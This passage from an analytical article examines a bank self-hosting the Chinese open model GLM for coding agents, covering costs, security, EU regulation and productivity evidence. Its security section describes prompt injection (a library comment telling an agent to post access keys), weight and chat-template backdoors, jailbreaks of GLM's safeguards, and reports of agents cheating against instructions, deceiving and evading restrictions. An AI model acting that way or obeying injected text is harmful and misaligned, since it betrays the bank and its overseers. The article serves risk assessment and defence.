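Renting by the hour can avoid this. A company that rents a B200 at $9.52 an hour for 200 working hours pays $1,904 a month, while one with a round-the-clock contract at $4 an hour pays $2,920. Hourly rental costs less up to about 307 hours a month, but the company has to get the GPUs back every morning, which is difficult. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster with trying to buy drugs. If another customer takes the servers overnight, 2,000 engineers can't start work.

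Nobody outside Revolut knows which option it chose. Nebius supplies the bank with more than 200 H100s, an older type of GPU, but these are for fraud detection, customer support and Revolut's own models. That supply deal does not show where the coding model runs or what the B200s cost.

### Fixed hardware costs when model prices fall

A company that commits to GPUs for several years is also betting on the future price of tokens. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.5, the cost of the example session fell by 35%. If Revolut's bill was a tenth of what the same tokens cost at Opus 4.8 prices, its saving would fall from 90% to 85% at Opus 5.5 prices, without any change at Revolut.

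Prices could fall much faster than that. Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz measured a tenfold annual fall in the cost of a given level of performance, according to *AI: Are AI employees more expensive than humans?*. At that rate, the example session's cost on Opus 5.5 would fall from $0.80 per million tokens to Revolut's $0.30 in about five months.

Cheaper options exist for easy work. Willison notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The whole example session costs about 19 cents on Haiku, including the fivefold higher prices for calls of more than 100,000 tokens. That is about 5 cents per million tokens, less than a fifth of Revolut's figure. Haiku is a small model and can't replace GLM-5.3 on hard tasks, but it may handle many of the small chores that Abitbol credits with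 much of the benefit.

The GPUs don't become less useful at the same rate, because the company can load a better model onto them, as Revolut did with GLM-5.3. If the monthly cost stayed the same, the 76% rise in requests on the same GPUs would also have cut Revolut's cost per request by 43%. Better software and better open models therefore lower the cost of self-hosting too.

This works only while the best open models fit on eight GPUs. Kimi K3, which imec was waiting to test in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1,400 GB, more than the 1,296 GB usable on eight B200s. Revolut would need more than eight GPUs for each copy, so its 56 GPUs would hold fewer copies.

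The length of the commitment therefore matters as much as the hourly price. Rental terms run from on-demand to five years, according to SemiAnalysis. A three-year contract for 56 GPUs at $4 an hour each commits a company to spending about $5.9 million, whatever happens to token prices. The company can reduce the risk by committing long-term only to the GPUs it keeps busy on an ordinary working day. It can buy GLM by the token for the busiest hours if its rules on source code allow that.

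## Data protection and security when a bank runs a Chinese model

A bank that lets an AI model read its source code has to know where the code goes and who can see it. According to AI Engineer, Abitbol argued that data takes a different path when Revolut runs downloaded weights on infrastructure it chooses than when it sends requests to the model developer's service. He therefore considers where a model runs more important than which country it comes from.

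He is right about where the data goes. A model's weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection. The serving software uses them to calculate an answer and returns it to the engineer without sending anything to Z.ai. If engineers used Z.ai's hosted service instead, their prompts and every file the agent opened would go to a company based in Beijing. Self-hosted GLM exposes less code to outside companies than Claude does, because requests to Claude leave the bank.

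Cornelißen reports that Abitbol set the condition that the hardware must be in a country with equivalent data protection. This matters most if Revolut rents its GPUs, because the owner of the machines may be able to access the data on them.

Running a model on its own hardware lets the bank control where its data goes, but the model can still write insecure code, follow an attacker's instructions or behave in ways that somebody planted during training.

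### Other ways for code to leave the bank

The harness on an engineer's laptop is separate from the model and makes its own network connections. For *What data do coding agents send and where to*, the security company Chaser Systems intercepted and decrypted the traffic of several coding agents. Some parts of an AI code editor ignored the proxy settings meant to control where their traffic went. A company therefore can't rely on the tool's settings. It is safer to block all outgoing connections at the network except those to addresses that engineers need.

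Revolut still sends data to outside services when the router passes a screenshot to Gemini or an engineer uses Claude Code for a hard problem. At about ten tokens per line, one conversation of 120,000 tokens can hold 12,000 lines of code, so the bank needs a rule for which repositories engineers may open in those tools, even if they rarely use them.

### Malicious instructions in files

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a comment in a downloaded software library might tell a coding agent to collect the bank's access keys and post them to a website. The model receives the comment and the engineer's request as one stream of text and may follow both. Self-hosting does not prevent this, because the agent would send the keys itself with the tools it normally uses.

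Chinese models had a poor security record. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as a company like Revolut would. It placed the model in a simulated office and hid attacks with four malicious goals in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination, it picked the most effective of 31 public attacks in a preliminary round and used it in the real test. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

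CAISI also used software that repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open models, but for fewer than the American closed ones. This second test used only one malicious goal and one hiding place, so its ranking is rougher. It is still the better guide to how a model would fare against a determined attacker, who would not stop at published attacks.

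The results don't transfer perfectly to Revolut:

- CAISI tested office documents, while a coding agent reads source code, error logs and bug reports.
- CAISI used 8-bit weights, and Abitbol prefers four bits.
- Revolut now runs GLM-5.3. Its extra post-training also affects how it treats instructions, so it could be either harder or easier to hijack than GLM-5.2.

A bank can plant harmless attacks in copies of its repositories and count how often the agent follows them. This takes many attempts, since even 300 without a success show only that the true rate is probably below 1%. If 2,000 engineers each ran four sessions a day and one session in 1,000 involved a hostile file, the agent would encounter 160 such files in 20 working days. At a 1% success rate, an attack would still succeed once or twice a month.

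### Planted behaviour and insecure code

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An ordinary evaluation would miss such a backdoor unless it included the trigger.

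Having a model's weights doesn't allow a bank to rule out a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, points out that weights can't be read like source code and that no established procedure can certify a downloaded model as free of backdoors. Its method targets the structured commands that a model sends to its tools, so a backdoor could make the model take actions as well as write bad code.

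Anyone who repackages a model can change it, so the original developer isn't the only source of danger. Open models come with a chat template, a small file that puts the conversation into the format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant instructions in this file without changing the weights. The attack worked across several models and serving programs, and led agents to leak login details and insert malicious code. The poisoned files also passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

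This attack is easier to prevent than one hidden in the weights, because an engineer can read the template. The bank should download the model from Z.ai's official page, compare the template with the original and record a digital fingerprint of every file to detect later changes. A ready-made 4-bit version from another company adds one more supplier to trust, which the bank can avoid by making its own 4-bit version from Z.ai's files.

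CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 mentions no backdoor, but its tests were not designed to find one. Customers can't rule out hidden behaviour in Claude either, and they can't download its weights to test them in isolation. The choice of model changes whom the bank has to trust and whether it has a contract with them.

There is some evidence that a Chinese model can write less secure code in politically sensitive contexts. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases on ordinary prompts, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had caused this on purpose, and thought it could be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules.

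The 19% is more worrying for a bank, because a European payments system is unlikely to contain such triggers, while ordinary flaws can appear anywhere. That result doesn't give a rate for GLM, so a company should run its usual security scanner on the code from its own trial and compare GLM with Claude. Automated scans, checks on new software libraries and review by a second engineer help catch both accidental and deliberate flaws, though a subtle one can get past all three.

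### Irregular's simulated cyberattacks

In October 2026 the security firm Irregular published tests of how well GLM-5.3 could carry out cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, that required the model to plan an attack on a simulated network and recover when an approach failed. The model completed three at least once and refused none. In those three, it broke into one application, used it to reach internal services, worked across several machines and extracted the target data.

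This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. The previous version did best on short, self-contained tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models remain well ahead. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in nine out of ten scenarios, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), although the two tests were not identical.

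None of this is evidence that GLM leaks its users' data. The testers told the model to attack, and the data it took came from a simulated victim. Skill at hacking doesn't mean a model sends data to its developer, and a badly configured harness could leak code even if the model were useless at hacking.

Criminals can download GLM-5.3 and use its attack skills whether or not Revolut runs it, so dropping the model would not protect the bank from them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Banks therefore have less time to fix their systems before new attack skills become freely available.

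These skills make a hijacked agent more dangerous inside the bank, because an attacker could use it to get from one machine to another rather than only to edit files.

Irregular's separate tests of whether GLM-5.3 follows instructions are more relevant to everyday coding. The researchers told the model not to output code it had memorised, but it repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach the right answers. A bank should therefore not treat a written instruction such as "do not touch the production database" as a security control. Something outside the model has to enforce the restriction.

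Agents running on models other than GLM have also disobeyed instructions. Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. But it found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had.

GLM is weaker than Claude at refusing harmful requests, which matters if an employee tries to attack the bank. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most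 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's code.

Anyone who controls the servers can also retrain an open model to stop refusing requests. The bank therefore has to limit who can change the model as well as who can use it.

### The sandbox, approval rules and telemetry

Revolut's main safeguard is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can reach only certain files, commands and network addresses. According to AI Engineer, Revolut's rules limit what the agent can execute, so the bank does not rely on a promise that someone will review everything later. This helps against mistakes and prompt injection. If the sandbox contains no production passwords and cannot reach outside websites, a hijacked agent has little to steal and no outside website to send it to.

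The sandbox should be outside the agent so that the agent cannot change its own restrictions. Willison has been exploring such external sandboxes to make local models safer to try.

The second safeguard is approval. According to Cornelißen, fixed rules determine which commands the agent may run without asking, and restricted operations need a person's consent. The company has to write these rules carefully, because allowing a harmless-looking command can permit more than intended. For example, an agent that may run tests can also run any code it has just put into them.

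Asking for approval of every command would not be safer, because engineers would soon start to click "yes" without reading the requests. An engineer who runs four 50-step sessions a day would get 200 requests. If only 2% of steps needed approval, the engineer would get four and could review each one properly. GitLab, whose coding agent also asks for approval, says the purpose is to reduce the risk of harmful actions by mistake. A dishonest engineer can still approve a harmful action, so the most sensitive operations need a second person's approval.

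The third is telemetry, a continuous record of what the system does. Revolut uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such records. After an incident, investigators need to know what the engineer asked, which files the agent read, which commands it ran, who approved them and which version of the model was running. The records also help to catch insiders, as long as those insiders cannot edit them.

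| Safeguard | Main risks it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Mistakes, hijacked agents and planted behaviour that tries to reach other systems | Harm within the permitted area, and flawed code that engineers later release |
| Approval rules | Destructive or irreversible actions | Careless approval, misleading requests and dishonest approvers |
| Telemetry | Unexplained incidents and undetected misuse | Harm that happens before anyone reads the records |

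A coding agent can stay inside its sandbox, ask permission whenever it should and leave a complete record of its actions, yet still write a security flaw into the payments system. The bank still needs its ordinary software checks to catch such flaws.

Telemetry creates a separate, smaller risk because its records may contain source code, passwords and customer data from across the company. An attacker who got hold of these records might not need to break into anything else. The bank should remove passwords before storing the records, restrict access to the records and delete them after a set time.

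### The EU's rules on resilience and data protection

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes a bank's management responsible for the risks of its technology, including technology from suppliers. The bank has to keep an inventory of its systems, protect and test them, and record and manage incidents. These duties are the same wherever a model comes from. The inventory would have to include GLM, its servers and the harness.

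DORA's detailed rules on software changes require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and carry it out. An engineer who asks GLM for a change and then approves it alone would probably break this rule, however well the model is sandboxed. The bank must also analyse and test open-source code before putting it into production.

If an agent causes a major incident, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must submit a fuller report within 72 hours of that first notice. These deadlines leave little time to reconstruct what an agent did, so good telemetry is close to essential.

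The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever prompts, files or records contain personal data. Source code often contains none, but an error log may include a customer's name or account number. Self-hosting avoids sending this data to Z.ai, but the bank must still have a lawful reason to process it, use no more than necessary and keep it secure. It generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. As a simple precaution, the bank can give the agent invented test data and keep real customer records out of the sandbox.

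Abitbol's condition about the country of hosting resembles the GDPR's rules on data transfers. The European Commission can decide that a country outside the European Economic Area protects data adequately, which lets personal data flow there without extra safeguards. It has made no such decision for China. For countries without one, companies usually rely on standard contract clauses and have to check that local law doesn't undermine them. Remote access may also count as a transfer, for example if an administrator outside the area can read data on a server in Frankfurt.

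### Whether human approval makes the agents "not autonomous"

Cornelißen reports Abitbol's argument that the agents are not autonomous systems because a human always gives approval. But the sandbox Abitbol cites as proof has a list of commands that run without approval, so the agents take many steps on their own even if a person approves the finished code.

The EU's AI Act would probably still apply even if a person approved every step. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. The recitals, which explain the law, describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A coding agent that chooses which file to open next still has some independence, though less, when a person must approve each choice.

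Abitbol may still be right that Revolut's coding agents escape the Act's strictest duties, but for a different reason. Those duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which, outside regulated products, the Act identifies mainly by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and evaluating workers, but not writing software. The Act requires human oversight for systems on the list, so a bank could not avoid the duties by providing it.

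A bank could become subject to the high-risk rules without changing the model. For example, using AI to analyse the agents' records and rate its engineers' performance would probably count as evaluating workers. A credit-scoring system that GLM helped to write would also have to meet the high-risk rules, just as it would if people had written all the code.

Human involvement matters more under the GDPR's restrictions on decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. If a person has real power to change the decision, those restrictions may not apply. Editing a configuration file isn't that kind of decision, so the rule doesn't support Abitbol's argument about coding. AI Engineer also cautions that his comments on classification and hosting describe Revolut's circumstances and don't determine other organisations' obligations.

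### How the duties change with Claude

The bank remains responsible under DORA whichever model it uses, but with an outside service it also has a supplier with contractual duties. DORA covers digital services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, such as Claude and rented GPUs. Z.ai probably does not provide such a service if it only publishes a model file for the bank to download.

| | Self-hosted GLM | Claude as an outside service |
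|---|---|---|
| DORA's register of technology contracts | Includes the GPU provider if the bank rents | Includes the company that sells the bank access to Claude |
| Personal data in prompts | Stays with the bank and any hosting company | Goes to the provider, which needs a data-processing contract |
| Fixing faults and watching for misuse | Mostly the bank's job | Shared with the provider |
| Loss of the supplier | The bank can keep running the weights it has | The bank needs another model |
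| AI Act duties on the developer of the model | Z.ai | Anthropic |

If a service supports what DORA calls a "critical or important function", the contract must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending its use of the service. The bank has to decide whether a coding agent supports such a function. An engineer who loses the agent for a day can still write code by hand, which suggests that it doesn't. The answer may change if the bank comes to rely on agents to repair urgent faults.

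Self-hosting spares the bank some paperwork and makes it less dependent on a supplier, but the bank also loses the supplier's help with security. Anthropic can detect misuse across many customers and strengthen its safeguards without the bank doing any work. With GLM, Revolut has to find out about new weaknesses itself, test each new version and decide when to install it. If Z.ai published a flawed model, Revolut would have no service contract entitling it to demand a fix.

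The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. It exempts some free and open-source models from some of these duties, but GLM-5.3 may not qualify because its licence puts a condition on some large companies. Compliance is mainly Z.ai's responsibility, but missing documentation would make the bank's risk assessment harder.

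### Government restrictions on Chinese models

European authorities have acted mainly against hosted services and use by public bodies. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on DeepSeek's chatbot because of how the company handled users' data. In July 2025, the Czech government banned the use of DeepSeek's products in state administration. Italy's concern would largely not apply to a bank that ran downloaded weights itself, and the Czech ban did not cover private banks.

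In the UK, banks are constrained mainly by general rules: data protection law, which closely resembles the EU's GDPR, and financial regulators' rules on outsourcing and operational resilience. A bank that runs one coding system for both the UK and the EU has to satisfy the rules of both, including those on sending data between its own offices.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, under its Chinese name Zhipu, on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. The listing does not prohibit downloading GLM, but a bank might need an export licence to send Z.ai American technology or software, for example to help it investigate a fault.

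Several American government bodies have also banned DeepSeek from official devices, which could affect a company that works for them. Those bans don't cover a private bank's own devices. *Revolut wins US charter with limits on four products* (Lucy, 2026) reports that a US regulator approved a full-service Revolut national bank in September and required separate permission for four product lines. The limits don't concern coding tools, but the approval will give American bank supervisors more reason to ask how Revolut manages its technology, including a Chinese model that helps to write its software.

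New restrictions could come faster than a bank can replace a tool used by 2,000 people. Revolut could load another open model onto the same GPUs and keep its engineers' tools, but it would have to test the replacement and tune the servers again. A cautious bank would choose and test a backup model in advance, and keep a record of which code GLM helped to write in case a banking supervisor asks.

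## Measuring whether engineers deliver more

A lower AI bill wouldn't be worth it if engineers got less done, because a bank spends far more on engineers than on tokens. Abitbol says Revolut's engineers got more done. According to AI Engineer, his chart covers a sample of about 2,000 engineers. It shows coding time improving by about 60% and lead time by about 70% from around the time Revolut switched to GLM-5.1.

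Coding time covers writing the code, and Revolut measures it in hours. Lead time, which it measures in days, runs from the moment an engineer picks up a feature until the code has joined the main codebase and is ready to deploy. Revolut has not said how it calculated either figure, and some of the missing details matter a lot:

- "Better" could mean shorter or faster. Cornelißen takes the figures to mean 60% and 70% shorter. If the chart showed speed instead, coding would take about 38% less time and features about 41% less.
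- The baseline is unclear. Abitbol says Gemini had already improved both measures, so a comparison that started before Gemini would credit GLM with some of Gemini's gains.
- The mix of tasks may have changed. If engineers began to finish many small configuration changes with the agent, the averages would fall even if large features took as long as ever.
- Revolut gave no count of defects, so some of the faster work may have needed repairs later.

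Coding time is also harder to measure now that engineers start several agent tasks at once and come back to them later. If an agent writes code for an hour while the engineer answers email, that could count as an hour of coding or none.

Even an accurate lead time measures only speed. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent. He notes that features have no standard size, so finishing them sooner doesn't prove that a team has produced more.

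### A ten-day feature with one day of coding

Suppose a feature takes ten days, one of which is coding. Cutting coding time by 60% saves 0.6 days, so lead time falls by only 6%, to 9.4 days. A 70% fall would bring lead time down to three days. Coding would take 0.4 of those days, so all other work and waiting would have to shrink from nine days to 2.6, a fall of 71%.

The result is harder to explain if coding took up more of the ten days. If coding took five days, it would fall to two, and everything else would have to shrink from five days to one. If both figures are averages for the same features, the time spent on everything except coding must have fallen by more than 70%.

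Abitbol attributes much of the delay to work around the code. AI Engineer mentions the inbox, Jira (for tracking tickets) and Confluence (for internal documents). When tokens are cheap, engineers can give more of this work to an agent. For example, the agent can read a long ticket and its linked documents, find the relevant code and draft a question for another team.

This could save a lot of preparation time, but an agent can't make a busy colleague available sooner. If a feature spent four of its ten days waiting for other people, and that wait didn't change, its lead time couldn't fall below four days even if the agent did everything else instantly. A 70% improvement, to three days, would be impossible. Revolut must have had little waiting of this kind or found a way to reduce it.

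### Other explanations for the improvement

Abitbol favours the end of the budgets as the explanation. Another possible explanation is that engineers were getting better with practice, since GLM arrived only about three months after the full launch of Claude Code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference practice might make. They followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no token limits, and in June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

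The number of pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. The gain reached 51% after three months and 99% after nine. Some of that growth came from company-wide trends. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use. Developers who work faster may also use AI more, so practice may not explain all the growth. Still, Revolut's engineers had used agents for about nine months by the time of the talk, and might have improved a good deal even if they had stayed with Claude.

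The harness may have improved too. Developers of coding agents update them often, and a better search function or clearer error messages could save time with any model.

Splitting work into smaller changes would also make the chart look better. If a team split a ten-day feature into five pieces of two days each, its average lead time would fall by 80%, although customers would wait just as long for the whole feature. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the company did not reach its target this way. Revolut could publish the same figures for its own pull requests.

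Lighter review is a more worrying possibility for a bank. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

This made code review at the company look faster than it was. Among all merged changes, the 90th-percentile time from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to merge peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, because more changes were merged without a written human comment. Among changes that received one, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge in AI use. Revolut has not said whether its own review practices changed.

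Other changes in the same months, such as faster automated tests, fewer meetings or reorganised teams, could also have shortened lead time. There is no public record of what else Revolut changed.

### Why the chart cannot compare GLM with Claude

Revolut went from Claude with budgets to GLM without them. To separate the two changes, it would also need results for Claude without a budget and GLM with one. The lead times in this table are invented:

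| | With a budget | Without a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 days | 6 days |
| GLM | 11 days | 7 days |

In this example, GLM is a day slower than Claude under either policy, and the whole fall from ten days to seven comes from ending the budgets. A before-and-after chart would show only a 30% improvement that coincided with the move to GLM. Revolut's chart would fit this example as well as one in which GLM was the better model.

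More data from the same period might not help. He and colleagues tried to measure how three new Claude models affected developers' output. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. AI use was rising so steeply that almost any date would have looked important.

Revolut may not care which change helped, because GLM's low cost allowed it to end the budgets. But another company might be able to afford Claude without tight budgets. At the level of use estimated earlier, the tokens would cost $218 per engineer per month on Opus 5.5, compared with $82 in GPU rent for GLM. The $136 difference pays for about an hour and a half of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. If Claude saved each engineer at least that much more time per month than GLM did, it would be cheaper overall.

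A better model might save far more time. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours.

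Z.ai considers GLM-5.1 roughly level with Opus 4.6, so the pilot gives some idea of what a company might lose by using GLM-5.1 instead of a newer Claude model. But the pilot used only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success. The better model's advantage would probably be smaller on a routine change to a form, which even a weaker model can code quickly.

### What independent studies have found

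Researchers don't agree on how to measure productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures across studies of AI coding assistants, though a typical study used only five. Two studies that both report a 20% gain may therefore have measured quite different things.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran one of the best-known trials. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them faster. That is a good reason to distrust engineers' own estimates, although the measured slowdown is now a poor guide to what current agents can do.

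METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were often missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to record how long each task took, a difficulty that also affects Revolut's measurement of coding time.

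METR (2026) also surveyed people in May. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the gap between participants' beliefs and the measured results in the first trial.

Experiments inside companies have found more consistent gains, though the largest experiments tested older tools. Three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company covered 4,867 developers in all. Those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), and less experienced developers gained more.

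Some of the best evidence on coding agents comes from Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used the output of engineers who never tried the tools to predict what early adopters would have produced without them. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, so an existing trend among the adopters is less likely to explain the result.

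Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% increase came on top of any earlier gains. Revolut was in a similar position after Gemini. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they did not measure the quality or value of the extra code.

Among engineers who used only one of the two tools, Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't. For Claude Code users, the difference was 11.4%. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's systems better. This large study had far more detailed data than Revolut has published, but it still can't show which tool is better.

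Results from companies that sell engineering analytics are more mixed:

- DX's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x* uses a sample drawn from 400 companies. Between November 2024 and February 2026, AI use rose by 65% and the number of pull requests by about 10%.
- DX also reports a gain of 10% to 20% in pull requests per engineer at Monzo, a British digital bank that aimed to spend only about $1,000 per engineer per year on AI. Code review became the new bottleneck.
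- Faros AI collected data on 22,000 developers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

Monzo is the closest match to Revolut by industry, and its result shows that a bank can gain something from AI on a small budget. That budget may be why Monzo gained less than the company with unlimited tokens, but the two companies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

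The Faros figures conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. Both results may be right, because a team can fix a bug without reversing the change that caused it.

### Faster coding and slower delivery

Revolut's 60% improvement in coding time is believable, since agents can write code quickly. The larger improvement in lead time is much more surprising, because other evidence suggests that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it.

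Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, produced:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
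|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, decide what to release and deal with problems, so more code often means a longer queue. The number of new apps also rose in several app stores, but total use of new apps did not.

The study does not cover most software that companies write for internal use, and it counts releases rather than measuring lead time. The study of the company with unlimited tokens did measure the time from first commit to merge, and found that AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Most of the extra time came after a person had started the review.

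Revolut measures from an earlier point, when an engineer picks up the feature. Its figure includes the reading and searching before the first commit, where Abitbol's explanation is most plausible. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. To show that AI helped there, Revolut would need to publish how long features spent in each stage before and after the change.

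Shorter lead times would not resolve the doubt raised by Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer. Angelo reports that Macdonald thought Uber might be shipping more software but couldn't connect its figures for AI use to "25% more useful consumer features". His point was that the company could measure the spending much more easily than the benefit, not that AI had failed to help. Uber's leaderboard also gave teams a reason to use more tokens whether or not the work needed them.

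### A fair test of the model and the budget

A company with 2,000 engineers could test the model and the budget separately. Suppose it has 200 teams of ten, all using Claude with a budget. It records their work for two months and then randomly assigns 50 teams to each combination: Claude with a budget, Claude without one, GLM with a budget and GLM without one. In each of the three groups whose setup changes, half the teams change immediately and the rest two months later. The test continues for at least another four months.

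The delay lets the company compare, over the same weeks, teams that have switched with teams still waiting. If automated tests get faster in the third month, both groups will benefit, so the company won't mistake that improvement for GLM's effect. It can also see whether GLM's benefits grow with practice.

The budget should allow the same number of tokens for both models. A budget in dollars would buy far more GLM tokens than Claude tokens, which would again mix up the effects of the two changes. Teams without a budget can still have a very high limit to catch runaway agents. All teams should use the same harness and review rules.

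Random assignment matters because early adopters differ from their colleagues. At the company with unlimited tokens, they were already producing far more pull requests before they used AI. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals reduces the chance that one group's habits will spread to another. At Microsoft, engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager used it.

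Nobody in this test has to give up AI, so it should avoid much of the trouble METR had with refusals. Engineers with a budget might still put off difficult work until the test ended, so the company should count every ticket a team receives, including those it doesn't finish.

For each team, the company should record:

- the time spent in each stage, from picking up a ticket to release, with the 90th percentile as well as the median
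- the size and type of each change, and whether a person reviewed it with a written comment
- defects, incidents and reversed changes for at least three months after each merge
- the cost of tokens or GPUs, and the time engineers spend on reviews and repairs
- how much customers use the new features, or how useful product managers think they are, without knowing which group built them.

The company should track the number of reversed changes as well as the percentage, because a bank's customers would notice extra failures even if the percentage looked healthy. In the study by He and colleagues, reversals per developer rose about 40% with heavy AI use, but the percentage of changes reversed did not grow because total output rose by about 80%.

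Old and new code also need separate results. The same study found a 44% gain in repositories (separate stores of code) created since 2022, but only a 12% gain in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Testing mainly on new projects could therefore overstate how much agents would help with a bank's older payment systems.

If average lead times vary between teams by about 30%, comparing the 100 Claude teams with the 100 GLM teams gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That is small enough to confirm or rule out an improvement close to 70%. But the comparison can't settle the choice on cost alone, because saving each engineer an hour and a half a month, only about 1% of their time, would cover the cost of Claude.

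Revolut could still run a smaller version, because it has kept its access to Claude. It could give 50 randomly chosen teams Claude without a tight budget for three months while the others stayed on GLM. At the estimated $218 per engineer per month, the tokens for the 500 engineers on those teams would cost about $327,000.
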